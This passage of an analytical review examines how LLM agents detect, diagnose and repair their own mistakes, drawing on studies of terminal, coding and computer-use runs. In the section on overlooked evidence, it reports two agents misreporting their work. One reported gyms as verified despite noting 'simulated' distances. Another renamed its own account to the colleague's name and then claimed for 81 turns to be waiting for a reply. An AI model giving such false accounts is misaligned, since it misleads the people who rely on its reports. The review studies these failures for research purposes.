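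A low share can therefore mean that an agent rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely recovers from them. An agent that fails after every mistake would have no mistakes in its successful runs, so its share would be zero.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in survival mainly to feedback. In software repair, a failing test often exposes a mistake and a passing test confirms the fix, while terminal tasks provide less feedback of this kind. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

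### Run length

Longer runs give an agent more chances to go wrong. In the software runs, a step that followed a correct step was wrong 3% of the time. If that rate were the same for every task, 26% of 10-step runs and 78% of 50-step runs would contain at least one mistake. The biology runs averaged only 10 steps, which may be one reason so few of the successful ones contain a mistake.

Mistakes also make runs longer. In the terminal study, a successful recovery took a median of five steps, so a 15-step run with a mistake might have been a 10-step run without it. Longer successful runs will therefore contain more mistakes, even if length doesn't cause them.

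Task difficulty further confounds the comparison, because hard tasks tend to produce both long runs and mistakes. Zhao and colleagues review an earlier analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Longer runs failed more often overall, but they failed less often once the analysis accounted for task difficulty. Nobody seems to have run the same check on mistakes in successful runs.

### Task difficulty

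The share of successful runs that contain a mistake can rise or fall as tasks get harder. Harder tasks probably lead to more mistakes, which raises the share, but they also make it harder to succeed after a mistake, which lowers it.

It also affects how much each task counts towards the average. In the terminal study, 21 agents attempted each task, and a task contributes one successful run for each agent that solved it. The 71% is therefore weighted towards the easier tasks, even though most runs in the full collection were on medium or hard ones (459 easy, 742 medium and 593 hard).

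Suppose 20 agents solve an easy task and half of their runs contain a recovery, while two agents solve a hard task and both recover from an error. Then 12 of the 22 successful runs, or 55%, contain a recovery, but the average of the two tasks' rates is 75%. Zhao and colleagues do not break the 71% down by difficulty. If recoveries were more common in successful runs on harder tasks, an average over tasks would be above 71%.

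### Stronger agents

All of these shares come from agents well behind the best of late 2026. The 21 agents in the terminal study passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks, and the research runs used models from 2025. No study appears to have published what share of the strongest current agents' successful runs contain a mistake.

Part of the reason is that many researchers study only failures. For example, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs in detail. They also found one run with a correct final answer but a faulty process, and left it out of their outcome statistics.

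On a fixed task, better agents probably make fewer mistakes in their successful runs, but they also succeed at harder tasks. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. When the models worked inside a coding agent's scaffold, GPT-6 Astra completed every task that involved moving around on foot, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 54%. Astra also completed 41% of the tasks that required intercepting a moving target, compared with 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and none for the other four models.

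Astra's successes therefore include a difficult kind of task that most of the other models' successes do not. If intercepting a target usually involves a few mistakes, Astra could make a mistake in a larger share of its successful runs than a weaker model does, even if it makes fewer mistakes on every task that both can complete.

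## How often a mistake is followed by repair or success

The share of successes that contain a mistake is calculated only from runs that passed, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to repair a mistake it has made. Two other rates measure what happens after a mistake. The repair rate is the fraction of all labelled mistakes that the agent repaired. The success rate after a mistake is the fraction of runs containing a mistake that passed.

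Four invented runs show how far these rates can differ:

| Run | Mistakes | Repaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | passed |
| B | 1 | 1 | passed |
| C | 3 | 2 | failed |
| D | 1 | 0 | failed |

One of the two successful runs included a repair (50%). The agent repaired three of its five mistakes (60%), but only one of the three runs with a mistake passed (33%). Run C accounted for two of the three repairs but failed because of its third mistake.

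### Converting the 71%

Let $s$ be the share of all runs that passed, $q$ the share of passing runs that contain a mistake, and $f$ the share of failed runs that contain one. The success rate after a mistake, $r$, is then

$$r = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + (1-s)\,f}$$

In the terminal study by Zhao and colleagues, $s$ is 34% (610 of 1,794 runs) and $q$ is 71%. The annotators marked a decisive error in every failed run, so $f$ is 100%. About 433 runs passed after an error and 1,184 failed after one, which makes $r$ about 27%. Scaled to 100 runs, the counts are:

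| | With an error | No observable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| **Failed** | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Of the 34 successes, 24 (71%) contain a repaired error. The same 24 are the only runs that passed among the 90 with an error (27%). The second rate is lower because every failure contains an error and failures outnumber successes by almost two to one.

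The zero in the table comes from the labelling rule, which required a decisive error in each failure. Under that rule, every run without an error is a success, so these counts cannot show how much an error lowers an agent's chance of passing.

The 27% also depends on assuming that no run passed with an unrepaired error and that the agent was responsible for every decisive error. If all 177 apparently clean successes had contained an unrepaired error, $r$ would rise to 34%, the overall pass rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute 8.8% of decisive errors to external blockers in the environment, and excluding those runs would raise $r$ to about 29%.

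The assumption about severity matters more because the errors in failed runs were serious enough to decide the outcome, while those in successful runs may have been minor. The 27% can therefore be used as the success rate after an error of any size, but it is probably too high for serious errors. $r$ falls to about 17% with the stricter shares that Rahman and colleagues found for terminal runs (23% of successes and 57% of failures) and the terminal study's pass rate.

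The result also depends heavily on how good the agents are. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81.8% of its runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. If 71% of those successes and all of the failures had contained an error, with the errors in the successes repaired, $r$ would be about 76%. If 40% of the successes had contained a repaired error, $r$ would be about 64%. Most runs with an error failed in the terminal study, but its agents were weaker, and the same may well not be true of the best current ones.

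### Success after a first serious mistake

Rahman and colleagues directly measured how often runs succeed after a mistake. Annotators found a first mistake in about 1,122 runs, and 343 of those (30.5%) still solved the task. About 58% of runs with no identified mistake solved it.

The 30.5% is close to the terminal study's 27%, but the two figures describe different mixtures of tasks. About 829 of the runs with a mistake came from terminal work, 259 from software repair and 34 from biology. The 30.5% is mostly an average of a low terminal rate (19%) and a high software rate (72%). With equal numbers of terminal and software runs, it would have been about 45%.

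It is fairer to compare 27% with 19%, since both are for terminal tasks. The second figure is lower, as expected under the stricter rule. It is also close to the 17% calculated above, but this agreement means little because the calculation used the shares that Rahman and colleagues found, and the two collections have similar pass rates.

The two collections probably also share runs, since both draw on the public release by Li and colleagues. That release supplied 71.4% of the runs in the terminal study, or about 1,280. At most 890 runs could be in both collections, because the Rahman group's terminal runs cover only ten of the terminal study's 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with 89 tasks per combination. Neither group has published a run-by-run comparison. The two terminal rates are best treated as based partly on the same runs.

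The 30.5% success rate after a mistake leaves out 588 failed runs that had no single turning point, about 43% of the failures Rahman and colleagues studied. Counting each of these as a run with a mistake would lower the rate to 343 of about 1,711, or 20%. That figure is probably too low, since some successful runs must also contain weak decisions, and those runs would have to be counted as well.

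Rahman and colleagues say that their recovery finding rests on smaller samples than their main results. They call it "directional", meaning that readers should trust its direction more than its exact size. But sampling error on 1,122 runs is only about three percentage points either way, if the runs are treated as independent. A different mix of tasks or a different definition of a mistake could change the figure much more.

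Of the 1,890 research runs that Wang and colleagues labelled as having an error, about 504 succeeded, which is also 27%. But in most of those successes the mistake was probably still uncorrected at the end, so the matching percentage does not support the figure from the terminal study.

### Selection by outcome

Researchers usually discard some runs before labelling the rest, and a run's outcome can affect whether they keep it. Li and colleagues started with 7,936 runs and first removed 1,425 that had timed out. Runs that time out have usually failed, often because the agent was stuck on a mistake, so removing them makes the success rate after a mistake look higher.

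Their later removal of short successes hardly changes this rate, because few of those runs are likely to have contained a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also excluded timeouts and incomplete runs, and acknowledge that this may bias their results. Only 75 runs are missing from their 89 tasks, and even if all 75 had failed after an error, the success rate after an error would drop from 27% to 26%. The 151 benchmark tasks they left out are a bigger concern, because requiring a run from every agent probably removed many tasks on which agents tend to run out of time.

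Researchers can also select runs deliberately. Rahman and colleagues chose the 1,423 runs in their benchmark to test how well models find mistakes. In the benchmark's terminal portion, 75% of runs contain a mistake, compared with 45% in the collection they came from. A success rate calculated from the benchmark would therefore reflect the researchers' choices as much as the agents' behaviour. The 30.5% comes from the larger collection, so it avoids this problem.

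### How often agents repair a mistake

Duan and colleagues labeled each mistake as repaired or unrepaired. They found 1,403 errors across the 1,259 runs in ReInBench, and the agents repaired 725 of them (51.7%). The earlier figures are not repair rates, because Zhao and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues did not label mistakes this way.

The rate was 54.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop and browser applications, and 32.8% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. All the web runs used GPT-5 in one scaffold, while the OSWorld runs used three other models, so the difference doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. The web logs also lacked screenshots, which may have hidden some repairs.

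The OSWorld runs allow a better comparison, because the three models attempted largely the same tasks:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 | 343 |
| Errors | 588 | 343 | 271 |
| Errors repaired | 268 | 226 | 165 |
| Repair rate, all tasks | 45.6% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
| Repair rate, shared tasks | 43.8% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

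The last row is calculated from the counts. The row for shared tasks covers only tasks on which all three models made an error. The gap between the two Claude models is about 20 percentage points in both comparisons, so differences in tasks do not explain it. Kimi K2.5 does noticeably worse on the shared tasks, which suggests that some of its other repairs were on tasks where errors were easier to fix.

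Models in the shared-task comparison can still make different errors. One may click the wrong button while another misunderstands the request. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at repairing errors, or its errors may be easier to repair.

A higher repair rate does not always leave fewer errors unrepaired. Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but it made more errors and finished with slightly more unrepaired ones per run.

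Duan and colleagues also checked whether the models succeeded at repair on the same tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three models did so on 7.8%, and only one did on 52.9%. Repair therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and task. Chance must also play a part, because each model attempted each task only once.

Snorkel AI reports much higher repair rates for coding agents: 87.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 83.5% for Qwen 3 Coder and 70.2% for Nemotron 3 Nano. These rates are not directly comparable with those from ReInBench because so many of the errors in Snorkel AI's data are routine command-line errors.

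The labels behind them also look loose. Snorkel AI labels 42.0% of Nemotron's errors as fatal and 70.2% as recovered. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the errors must carry both labels, which shouldn't happen if a fatal error is one that ends a run's chance of success.

### Whether repair leads to success

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error. Duan and colleagues compared how often these runs completed the task:

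| Errors repaired in the run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

On average, agents repaired 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% of those in failed runs. Roughly a third of the 727 runs succeeded, based on the estimate given earlier.

Repair and success are clearly correlated, but neither guarantees the other. Agents failed 40% of the runs in which they had repaired every labelled error. They may have lacked the ability to finish, or made a mistake that the annotators missed. About a fifth of the runs with no repairs passed, presumably because the errors did not affect anything the final check covered.

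The table doesn't show that repairing every error triples an agent's chance of success, because task difficulty could produce the same pattern even if repairs had no effect. Suppose there are 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, each with one error. Agents repair 80% of the errors on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. They pass 75% of the easy runs and 5% of the hard ones, whether or not they repaired the error. Overall, they would pass 61% of the runs with a repaired error and 19% of the rest.

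| | Easy runs | Hard runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error repaired** | 80 | 20 | 60 + 1 = 61% |
| **Error not repaired** | 20 | 80 | 15 + 4 = 19% |

The gap is almost the same as the real one. Repairs surely help in practice, since an agent that has typed into the wrong field must fix this before it can submit a correct form. But the completion rates cannot show how much of the gap comes from repair.

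Error severity creates a similar problem. A mistyped file name is easy to fix and does little damage, while a misunderstanding of the task is harder to fix and may already have affected everything the agent has produced. Runs with minor errors would therefore have both more repairs and more successes.

A run needs at least two errors to fall into the "some" group, but only one to fall into the others. The "some" group is therefore likely to contain longer runs and harder tasks, which could explain why its completion rate is slightly lower than that of runs with no repairs. The lower rate doesn't show that partial repair is useless.

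Duan and colleagues count an error as unrepaired if the agent has not fixed it by the end of the recorded run. An error near the end of a run is therefore less likely to count as repaired than the same error near the beginning. An agent that gives up or reaches its step limit soon after an error has little chance to fix it, and the early end then causes both the failure and the missing repair.

Comparing two continuations of the same run avoids these problems. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with a small model, Qwen3-14B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At a fixed point in each run, they showed the agent an out-of-date description of its surroundings. They then continued the run twice from the same state, once normally and once with an extra command that fetched the current description. The experimenters' program issued the extra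 command, so it counts as an intervention rather than a repair, but the same reasoning applies to repairs.

Across 106 tasks, the extra command turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The other 79 outcomes did not change. The success rate rose by 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 16.0). Counting every success that followed the command would have credited it with runs that would have passed anyway and left out the ten it turned into failures. When the original description was correct, the command turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures.

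Even the rescues may not be due to the corrected information. Xiao and colleagues also ran the same command with its output hidden from the agent, and this rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full command had rescued. Something else about the interruption must have changed those eight runs. An annotator who saw only the successful run, with the correct description followed by a pass, would probably have recorded a repair that saved the task.

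The same experiments also measured how much an error lowers the success rate. On 75 further tasks, the agent passed 81% of runs when every description it saw was correct and 60% when one was two actions out of date, with no extra command in either case. Both conditions used the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap. The out-of-date description was an injected error, however, and an agent's own mistakes may lower the success rate by more or less.

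There is some evidence from computer-use agents that going back to a point before a mistake helps. Bang, Park and colleagues found in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) that a few retries from just before the suspected error solved more previously failed tasks than the same number of fresh starts. Retries from a random earlier step also did better than fresh starts, so part of the benefit may come from keeping earlier work.

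## How agents notice and repair mistakes

A repair usually passes through five stages. If an agent's script crashes because a library is missing, the error message is the signal. The agent notices that something is wrong (detection), works out that the library is missing (diagnosis), installs it (correction) and reruns the script to see whether it works (confirmation). A repair can fail at any stage, and some mistakes disappear without the agent going through all five.

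### Signals and responses

In their terminal study, Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. The agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. They conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

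The 92% must refer only to runs that contained a signal, since 26% of successful runs had none. If the 37% also refers only to such runs, agents responded to a signal in about 68% of all successful runs and 27% of all failed ones.

Part of this gap comes from the labels. The annotators read each failed run to the end and then marked its lock-in, the point after which no correct recovery followed. A successful run has no lock-in, so its agent could respond at any time. In failed runs, lock-in came a median of one step after the decisive error, and in 39% of them both fell on the same step. The first visible sign of failure also tended to come too late for the agent to respond before lock-in. It typically appeared around step 16, but half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12.

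In a fairer comparison, an annotator who didn't know how the run ended would take each signal as it appeared and record whether the agent responded within a few steps. The gap might well remain, but it would probably be smaller.

A forgotten requirement doesn't trigger an error message, so an agent can notice it only by comparing its work with the task again. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read the opening part of 600 runs and judge whether each run had already passed lock-in. The model caught 18.2% of the locked-in runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the core requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%.

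An agent may respond wrongly even to an explicit error message. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the same error text can lead a model to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation.

### Evidence that agents do not use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions, for evidence that could have alerted the agents to their errors. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

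In another reported run, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the record showed what had gone wrong, but nothing forced the agent to look at them again, because waiting for a reply is normal and produces no error.

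In each failed run, Wang and colleagues traced the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure. Agents responded to this error in 34 of the 95 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed it. This result follows largely from the selection method, because an error that the agents had fully repaired could not qualify. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the start of the failure later than earlier human annotators had, mostly because the agents had already fully repaired the error that those annotators had marked.

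Claude assigned the labels, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well it agreed with human annotators. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how repairs go wrong in failed runs than of how often agents overlook evidence in general.

### Repairs without visible recognition

In ReInBench, Duan and colleagues marked a moment of recognition if the agent acknowledged the error or took an action clearly aimed at correcting it. The 172 silent repairs, which had no such moment, made up 23% of repairs in the OSWorld tasks and 33% in the web tasks, where the logs contained less evidence.

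Duan and colleagues suggest that some errors are temporary lapses, which end when the agent continues the task. One example is the shopping agent that eventually stopped looping between two product pages.

This counts as a repair here, but it is debatable whether it shows any ability to recover. The loop did no damage, and the agent could leave it at any step by choosing the right product. If it had a 30% chance of doing so at each step, it would leave the loop within five steps 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$), even if it never noticed that it was repeating itself, so this kind of repair is weak evidence that the agent can detect its mistakes. It also works only for mistakes that don't need to be undone, which rules out mistakes such as deleting the wrong file.

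However, an agent may notice a mistake without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into models' own reasoning and asked the models to check it. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the false claim in none of 30 arithmetic problems. When the researchers also presented the same claim as an entry in the system's memory, the model rejected it in 87% of the problems.

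This change made the models more likely to name the error, but it did not improve their final answers. Chen and colleagues explain that the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. An annotator reading such a log would not see the model recognize the error, even though the model had not relied on it. The models may also have named the error more often partly because the claim was repeated, since they saw it a second time only in the versions with a new label.

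### Software agents and terminal agents

After a first mistake, software agents solved the task far more often than terminal agents (72% against 19%). Yet Rahman and colleagues found that terminal agents usually noticed the mistake, while in 76% of software repair cases the agents never acknowledged it in their reasoning.

These percentages cover only runs in which annotators found a first mistake (259 in software repair and 829 in terminal work). Agents never noticed the first mistake in 38.5% of all 1,122 runs that had one, including those in biology. This implies that terminal agents overlooked about a quarter of their first mistakes.

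Rahman and colleagues attribute the software agents' higher success rate to feedback from tests. An agent that reads a failing test and fixes its code has noticed the mistake in the ordinary sense, but the labelling rule counts a reaction to an error message as noticing only if the agent acknowledges that it went wrong. So if tests explain the high success rate, many of the software agents must have corrected their code without saying that they had been wrong. Others may have passed with the mistake still in place.

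Differences in logging could also exaggerate the contrast. OpenHands, a scaffold used in some of the software runs but none of the terminal runs, does not record the agent's reasoning. If the models that labelled the runs treated missing reasoning as a failure to notice a mistake, they would have undercounted the mistakes that software agents noticed.

Rahman and colleagues also compared runs where the agent noticed its first mistake with runs where it did not. Within each kind of task, noticing made almost no difference to the success rate. The numbers of runs and the combined rates in this table are estimates based on the paper's percentages.

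| | Agent noticed the mistake | Agent did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Software repair** | 76% of about 62 runs solved | 76% of about 197 runs solved |
| **Terminal** | 18% of about 622 runs solved | 16% of about 207 runs solved |
| **Combined** | about 23% solved | about 45% solved |

In the combined figures, agents that noticed a mistake succeeded half as often as agents that didn't. This is because most of the agents that noticed were working on terminal tasks, where success after a mistake was rare whether or not the agent noticed it. The result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

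The rates within each kind of task do not quite match the totals. If 76% of software runs succeeded whether or not the agent noticed a mistake, the total should also be 76%, not 72%. The comparison may leave out some runs.

Noticing mistakes may still help, despite the equal rates. Agents usually noticed a mistake only after an error message, and caught one with nothing visibly broken in only about one run in seven. Mistakes that produce error messages may be harder to fix than those that pass unnoticed, which would hide any benefit of noticing. Some agents may also have noticed too late. The comparison suggests that noticing alone is often not enough for success, especially in terminal work.

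### Finding the cause

An agent that notices a problem can still misjudge its cause. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed terminal runs, the agent spent most of its steps after lock-in trying to fix something that was not broken, though each fix could be sensible in itself. These runs account for 39% of all steps agents took after lock-in, and they continued for a median of 21 steps.

Research on ordinary software bugs gives a more detailed picture of diagnosis. These bugs were in the program before the agent started, so they are not the agent's own mistakes, but fixing them requires similar stages. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), researchers measured how far 14 agents got in finding and fixing bugs in interactive software:

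| Stage | Share of runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the feature containing the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 43.8% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |

Agents failed most often before diagnosis. They often reached the right feature but never performed the interaction that would expose the bug, or they saw the faulty behaviour without recognizing it as a fault. Of the runs that identified the faulty behaviour, 88% found the cause, and 94% of those fixed the bug.

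Diagnosis is harder when a program runs across many machines. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), agents rarely revised their first hypothesis. One bug report emphasized quorum behaviour (how a group of servers reaches agreement), but the cause was in a more general server file. An agent that started in the quorum code could develop a coherent but wrong explanation, and its keyword searches there no longer led to the right file. Agents often have no quick way to test a diagnosis, as they do for a fix.

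Agents can fix many more bugs when they are given a better diagnosis. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), researchers ran passing and failing tests, found where the failing runs diverged, and added a short explanation to the bug report. Across five agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of 300 bugs resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. Agents that already ran the same tests also improved, so the failing tests evidently didn't provide all the information they needed. Because the agents were given the explanation, the result does not show that they could have produced it themselves.

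### Correcting the mistake and checking the result

Agents usually change course when told what is wrong and what to do instead. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and sends them guidance when they get stuck in a loop, misuse a tool or depart from the user's instructions. In 5,194 runs with a single intervention, 91% of the agents stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, as judged by a language model.

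This guidance is an intervention, not a repair by the agent, but it separates correction from the earlier stages. The result suggests that agents can often correct their behaviour once someone else has noticed and diagnosed the mistake. The 91% probably overstates the effect of the guidance, because some agents would have stopped anyway, like the shopping agent in its loop. Stopping an unwanted behaviour is also easier than undoing its effects. An agent may stop editing the wrong file without restoring what it has already changed.

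Without such guidance, a correction may change the agent's actions but not the belief behind them. Wang and colleagues found that a typical response to a loop was a new plan based on the same false belief. The agent then took a different action, but the loop came back in another form.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), a study of 9,374 coding runs, found that strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps validating their work, compared with 12% to 19% for weak agents. The difference held for both simple and complex tasks. Running more tests might not be enough for a weak agent to catch up, because strong agents may also choose better tests and make better use of the results.

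Frequent checking does not necessarily mean that an agent will repair its mistakes. In 28% of the failed terminal runs, agents spent most of their steps after lock-in on checks that could no longer change the outcome. A check helps only if it can reveal the mistake while the agent still has time to fix it.

### How long repairs take

In the terminal study, successful repairs took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents limit the effort they put into a repair, because an attempt that has lasted much longer than usual is probably aimed at the wrong cause.

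The two medians alone do not support a particular limit. A successful repair ends when it works, but a failed attempt continues until the agent gives up or the run ends, so its length partly depends on how persistent the agent was. The median successful repair took five steps, so up to half took longer. Setting a limit would require knowing how many of the attempts still under way after, for example, ten steps eventually succeeded.

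Duan and colleagues found shorter repairs, with a median of two steps in OSWorld tasks and three in web tasks. The longest took 78 steps in OSWorld and 48 on the web. These figures cover only the 666 repaired errors for which the annotators could identify both a start and an end.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- **End point.** Duan and colleagues stop counting when the particular error is gone, even if the agent still has work to do before it is back on course. Zhao and colleagues count until the agent returns to a path that leads to success.
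- **Feedback.** A computer-use agent normally sees a new screenshot after each click, so a wrong click can be obvious at once. A terminal command may fail without printing anything.
- **Size of a step.** Undoing a wrong click may take one more click, while repairing a program may require the agent to read code, edit it and run it again.
- **Choice of runs.** ReInBench includes repairs in runs that later failed, while the terminal median covers only successful runs.

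The data do not show how much each difference contributes.

In ReInBench, agents that recognized an error usually did so about one step after making it. The time from recognition to repair varied much more. In OSWorld tasks, agents completed 73.3% of repairs within two steps of recognizing the error, but the rest could take many more steps. These times exclude errors that agents never recognized or never repaired, so they are not evidence that agents generally notice mistakes quickly.

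Models that repaired a larger share of their errors did not repair them noticeably faster. On the tasks shared by all three OSWorld models, each had a median repair time of two steps, although their repair rates ranged from 44% to 64%.

### Repairing the same kind of mistake again

To test whether repairing one mistake makes later ones easier to repair, Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs in which both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs in which the types differed.

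Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that experience helps, since an agent can reuse a correction that worked earlier in the run. This is plausible because the earlier repair is still in the record when the agent chooses its next action.

The same pattern could also arise without any learning, if some types of error are simply easier to repair. Each pair begins with an error that the agent repaired, which favours the easy types, and in a same-type pair the later error is then likely to be easy as well. Suppose agents always repair 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, whatever happened earlier. Take 400 runs with two errors each, 100 for every combination of easy and hard:

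| Earlier error, later error | Runs with the earlier error repaired | Of these, later error also repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, easy | 90 | 81 |
| Hard, hard | 30 | 9 |
| Easy, hard | 90 | 27 |
| Hard, easy | 30 | 27 |

Agents repair the later error in 90 of the 120 same-type pairs (75%) and in 54 of the 120 different-type pairs (45%). This gap is nearly identical to the one in ReInBench, although no agent in the example learned anything.

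Runs with many slips of the same type also get much more weight, because every two slips form a pair. A run where an agent makes and corrects the same slip six times contributes 15 same-type pairs, while a run with two such slips contributes one. A few runs with frequent, easily corrected slips could therefore raise the same-type figure considerably.

Repair times offer some further evidence of learning. When an agent repaired both errors in a pair, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs, compared with 52.5% of different-type pairs. These figures include ties, which are probably common because a repair typically takes two steps, so the share would exceed half even if agents had not become faster. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in repair times may partly reflect how hard each error type is to repair.

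A better test would compare errors of the same type, made by the same model on similar tasks, with and without an earlier repair in the run. Even if agents did better after an earlier repair, they would have learned only how to fix that kind of mistake, not how to avoid it, because they still made it again.

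## What repairs do to per-step error models

People often estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task from its chance of getting one step right. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step. The agent gets the first step right with probability $1-e$. If that leaves the odds on the next step unchanged, it gets the first two right with probability $(1-e)^2$ and all $n$ steps right with probability $(1-e)^n$. If any error also ruins the run, and a run without errors always passes, this is the success rate:

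$$S(n) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.03$, an agent completes 74% of 10-step tasks but only 5% of 100-step tasks. Its success rate halves every 23 steps.

### Testing the premises

Repairs most clearly contradict the premise that every error is fatal. Agents repaired about half of the labelled errors in ReInBench. They still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where annotators for Rahman and colleagues found a serious first mistake.

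Only about 58% of the runs in which those annotators found no mistake solved the task. A model based only on wrong steps therefore can't account for every failure.

The chance of an error also differs between runs. In the terminal runs, 5.3% of the steps that follow a correct step are wrong. If every run had that error rate, about 17% of runs of average length (33 steps) would contain no wrong step, but the annotators found no mistake in about 55% of runs. Varying run lengths explain some of this gap, because short runs are more often clean. But wrong steps must also be concentrated in certain runs, probably those on harder tasks.

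The mix of errors also changes within a run. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Late mistakes therefore often depend on earlier ones, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. The percentages are shares of all mistakes, so they don't show whether agents make fewer fresh errors as a run goes on.

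### Adding a chance of repair

Suppose that the agent repairs each error with probability $r$ and that a repaired error does no lasting harm. (From here on, $r$ stands for this chance, and no longer for the success rate after a mistake.) A step can now go three ways. The agent gets it right with probability $1-e$, makes an error and repairs it with probability $er$, or makes an error that ruins the run with probability $e(1-r)$. Only the last of these loses the run, so

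$$S(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With $e = 0.03$ and $r = 0.7$, the loss per step falls from 3% to 0.9%. Success over 100 steps rises from about 5% to about 40%, and the success rate halves every 77 steps instead of every 23.

The curve is still exponential, though. Repairs have changed the rate of decay and left its form alone. Three very different agents can therefore have the same success rate at every task length:

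| Error chance per step | Repair chance | Loss per step | Success over 100 steps | Successes with a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0% | 0.9% | 40% | 0% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.9% | 40% | 88% |
| 9% | 90% | 0.9% | 40% | over 99% |

The last column follows from the same model. A successful run has no errors with probability $\left(\frac{1-e}{1-e(1-r)}\right)^n$, and otherwise it contains at least one repair.

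So an exponential success curve is not evidence against repair. But when an agent repairs some of its mistakes, its loss rate can't be read as its error rate. Inferring from the 40% that the agent errs on 0.9% of steps would be right for the first agent in the table but wrong by a factor of ten for the third.

In the terminal study by Zhao and colleagues, about 34% of the runs passed, and about 10% of all runs passed without an observable error. If every run had 35 steps, the average length, and every task were equally hard, the loss rate would be about 3% per step and the error rate about 6.4%, so the agents would have repaired a little over half of their errors. These estimates are unreliable because the tasks were not equally hard and the annotators may have counted minor slips. But they show that an error rate inferred from success alone could easily be half the real one.

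The formula also leaves out the steps that repairs take. In the example with $e = 0.03$ and $r = 0.7$, a successful 100-step run contains about two repaired errors. At five steps per repair, the median in the terminal study, the run needs about ten extra steps. If the scaffold stops every run at 100 steps, some runs will fail because the agent ran out of steps while recovering from an error.

### Errors that follow errors

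A wrong step is much more likely after another wrong step. The first four rows of this table use the step labels that Rahman and colleagues report, and the predictions come from applying the simple formula to those labels.

| | Software repair | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
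| Implied share of all steps that are wrong | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Predicted success, using the share of all steps | 25% | 2% |
| Predicted success, using the rate after a correct step | 43% | 17% |
| Actual success | about 74% | about 37% |

The two predictions differ because errors come in clusters. If every error were fatal, only the first would matter, so the rate after a correct step would be the right one to use. A rate that counts all wrong steps includes the later errors in each cluster, even though the run would already have failed. Even the better prediction is far too low in both columns, as expected if many errors are not fatal.

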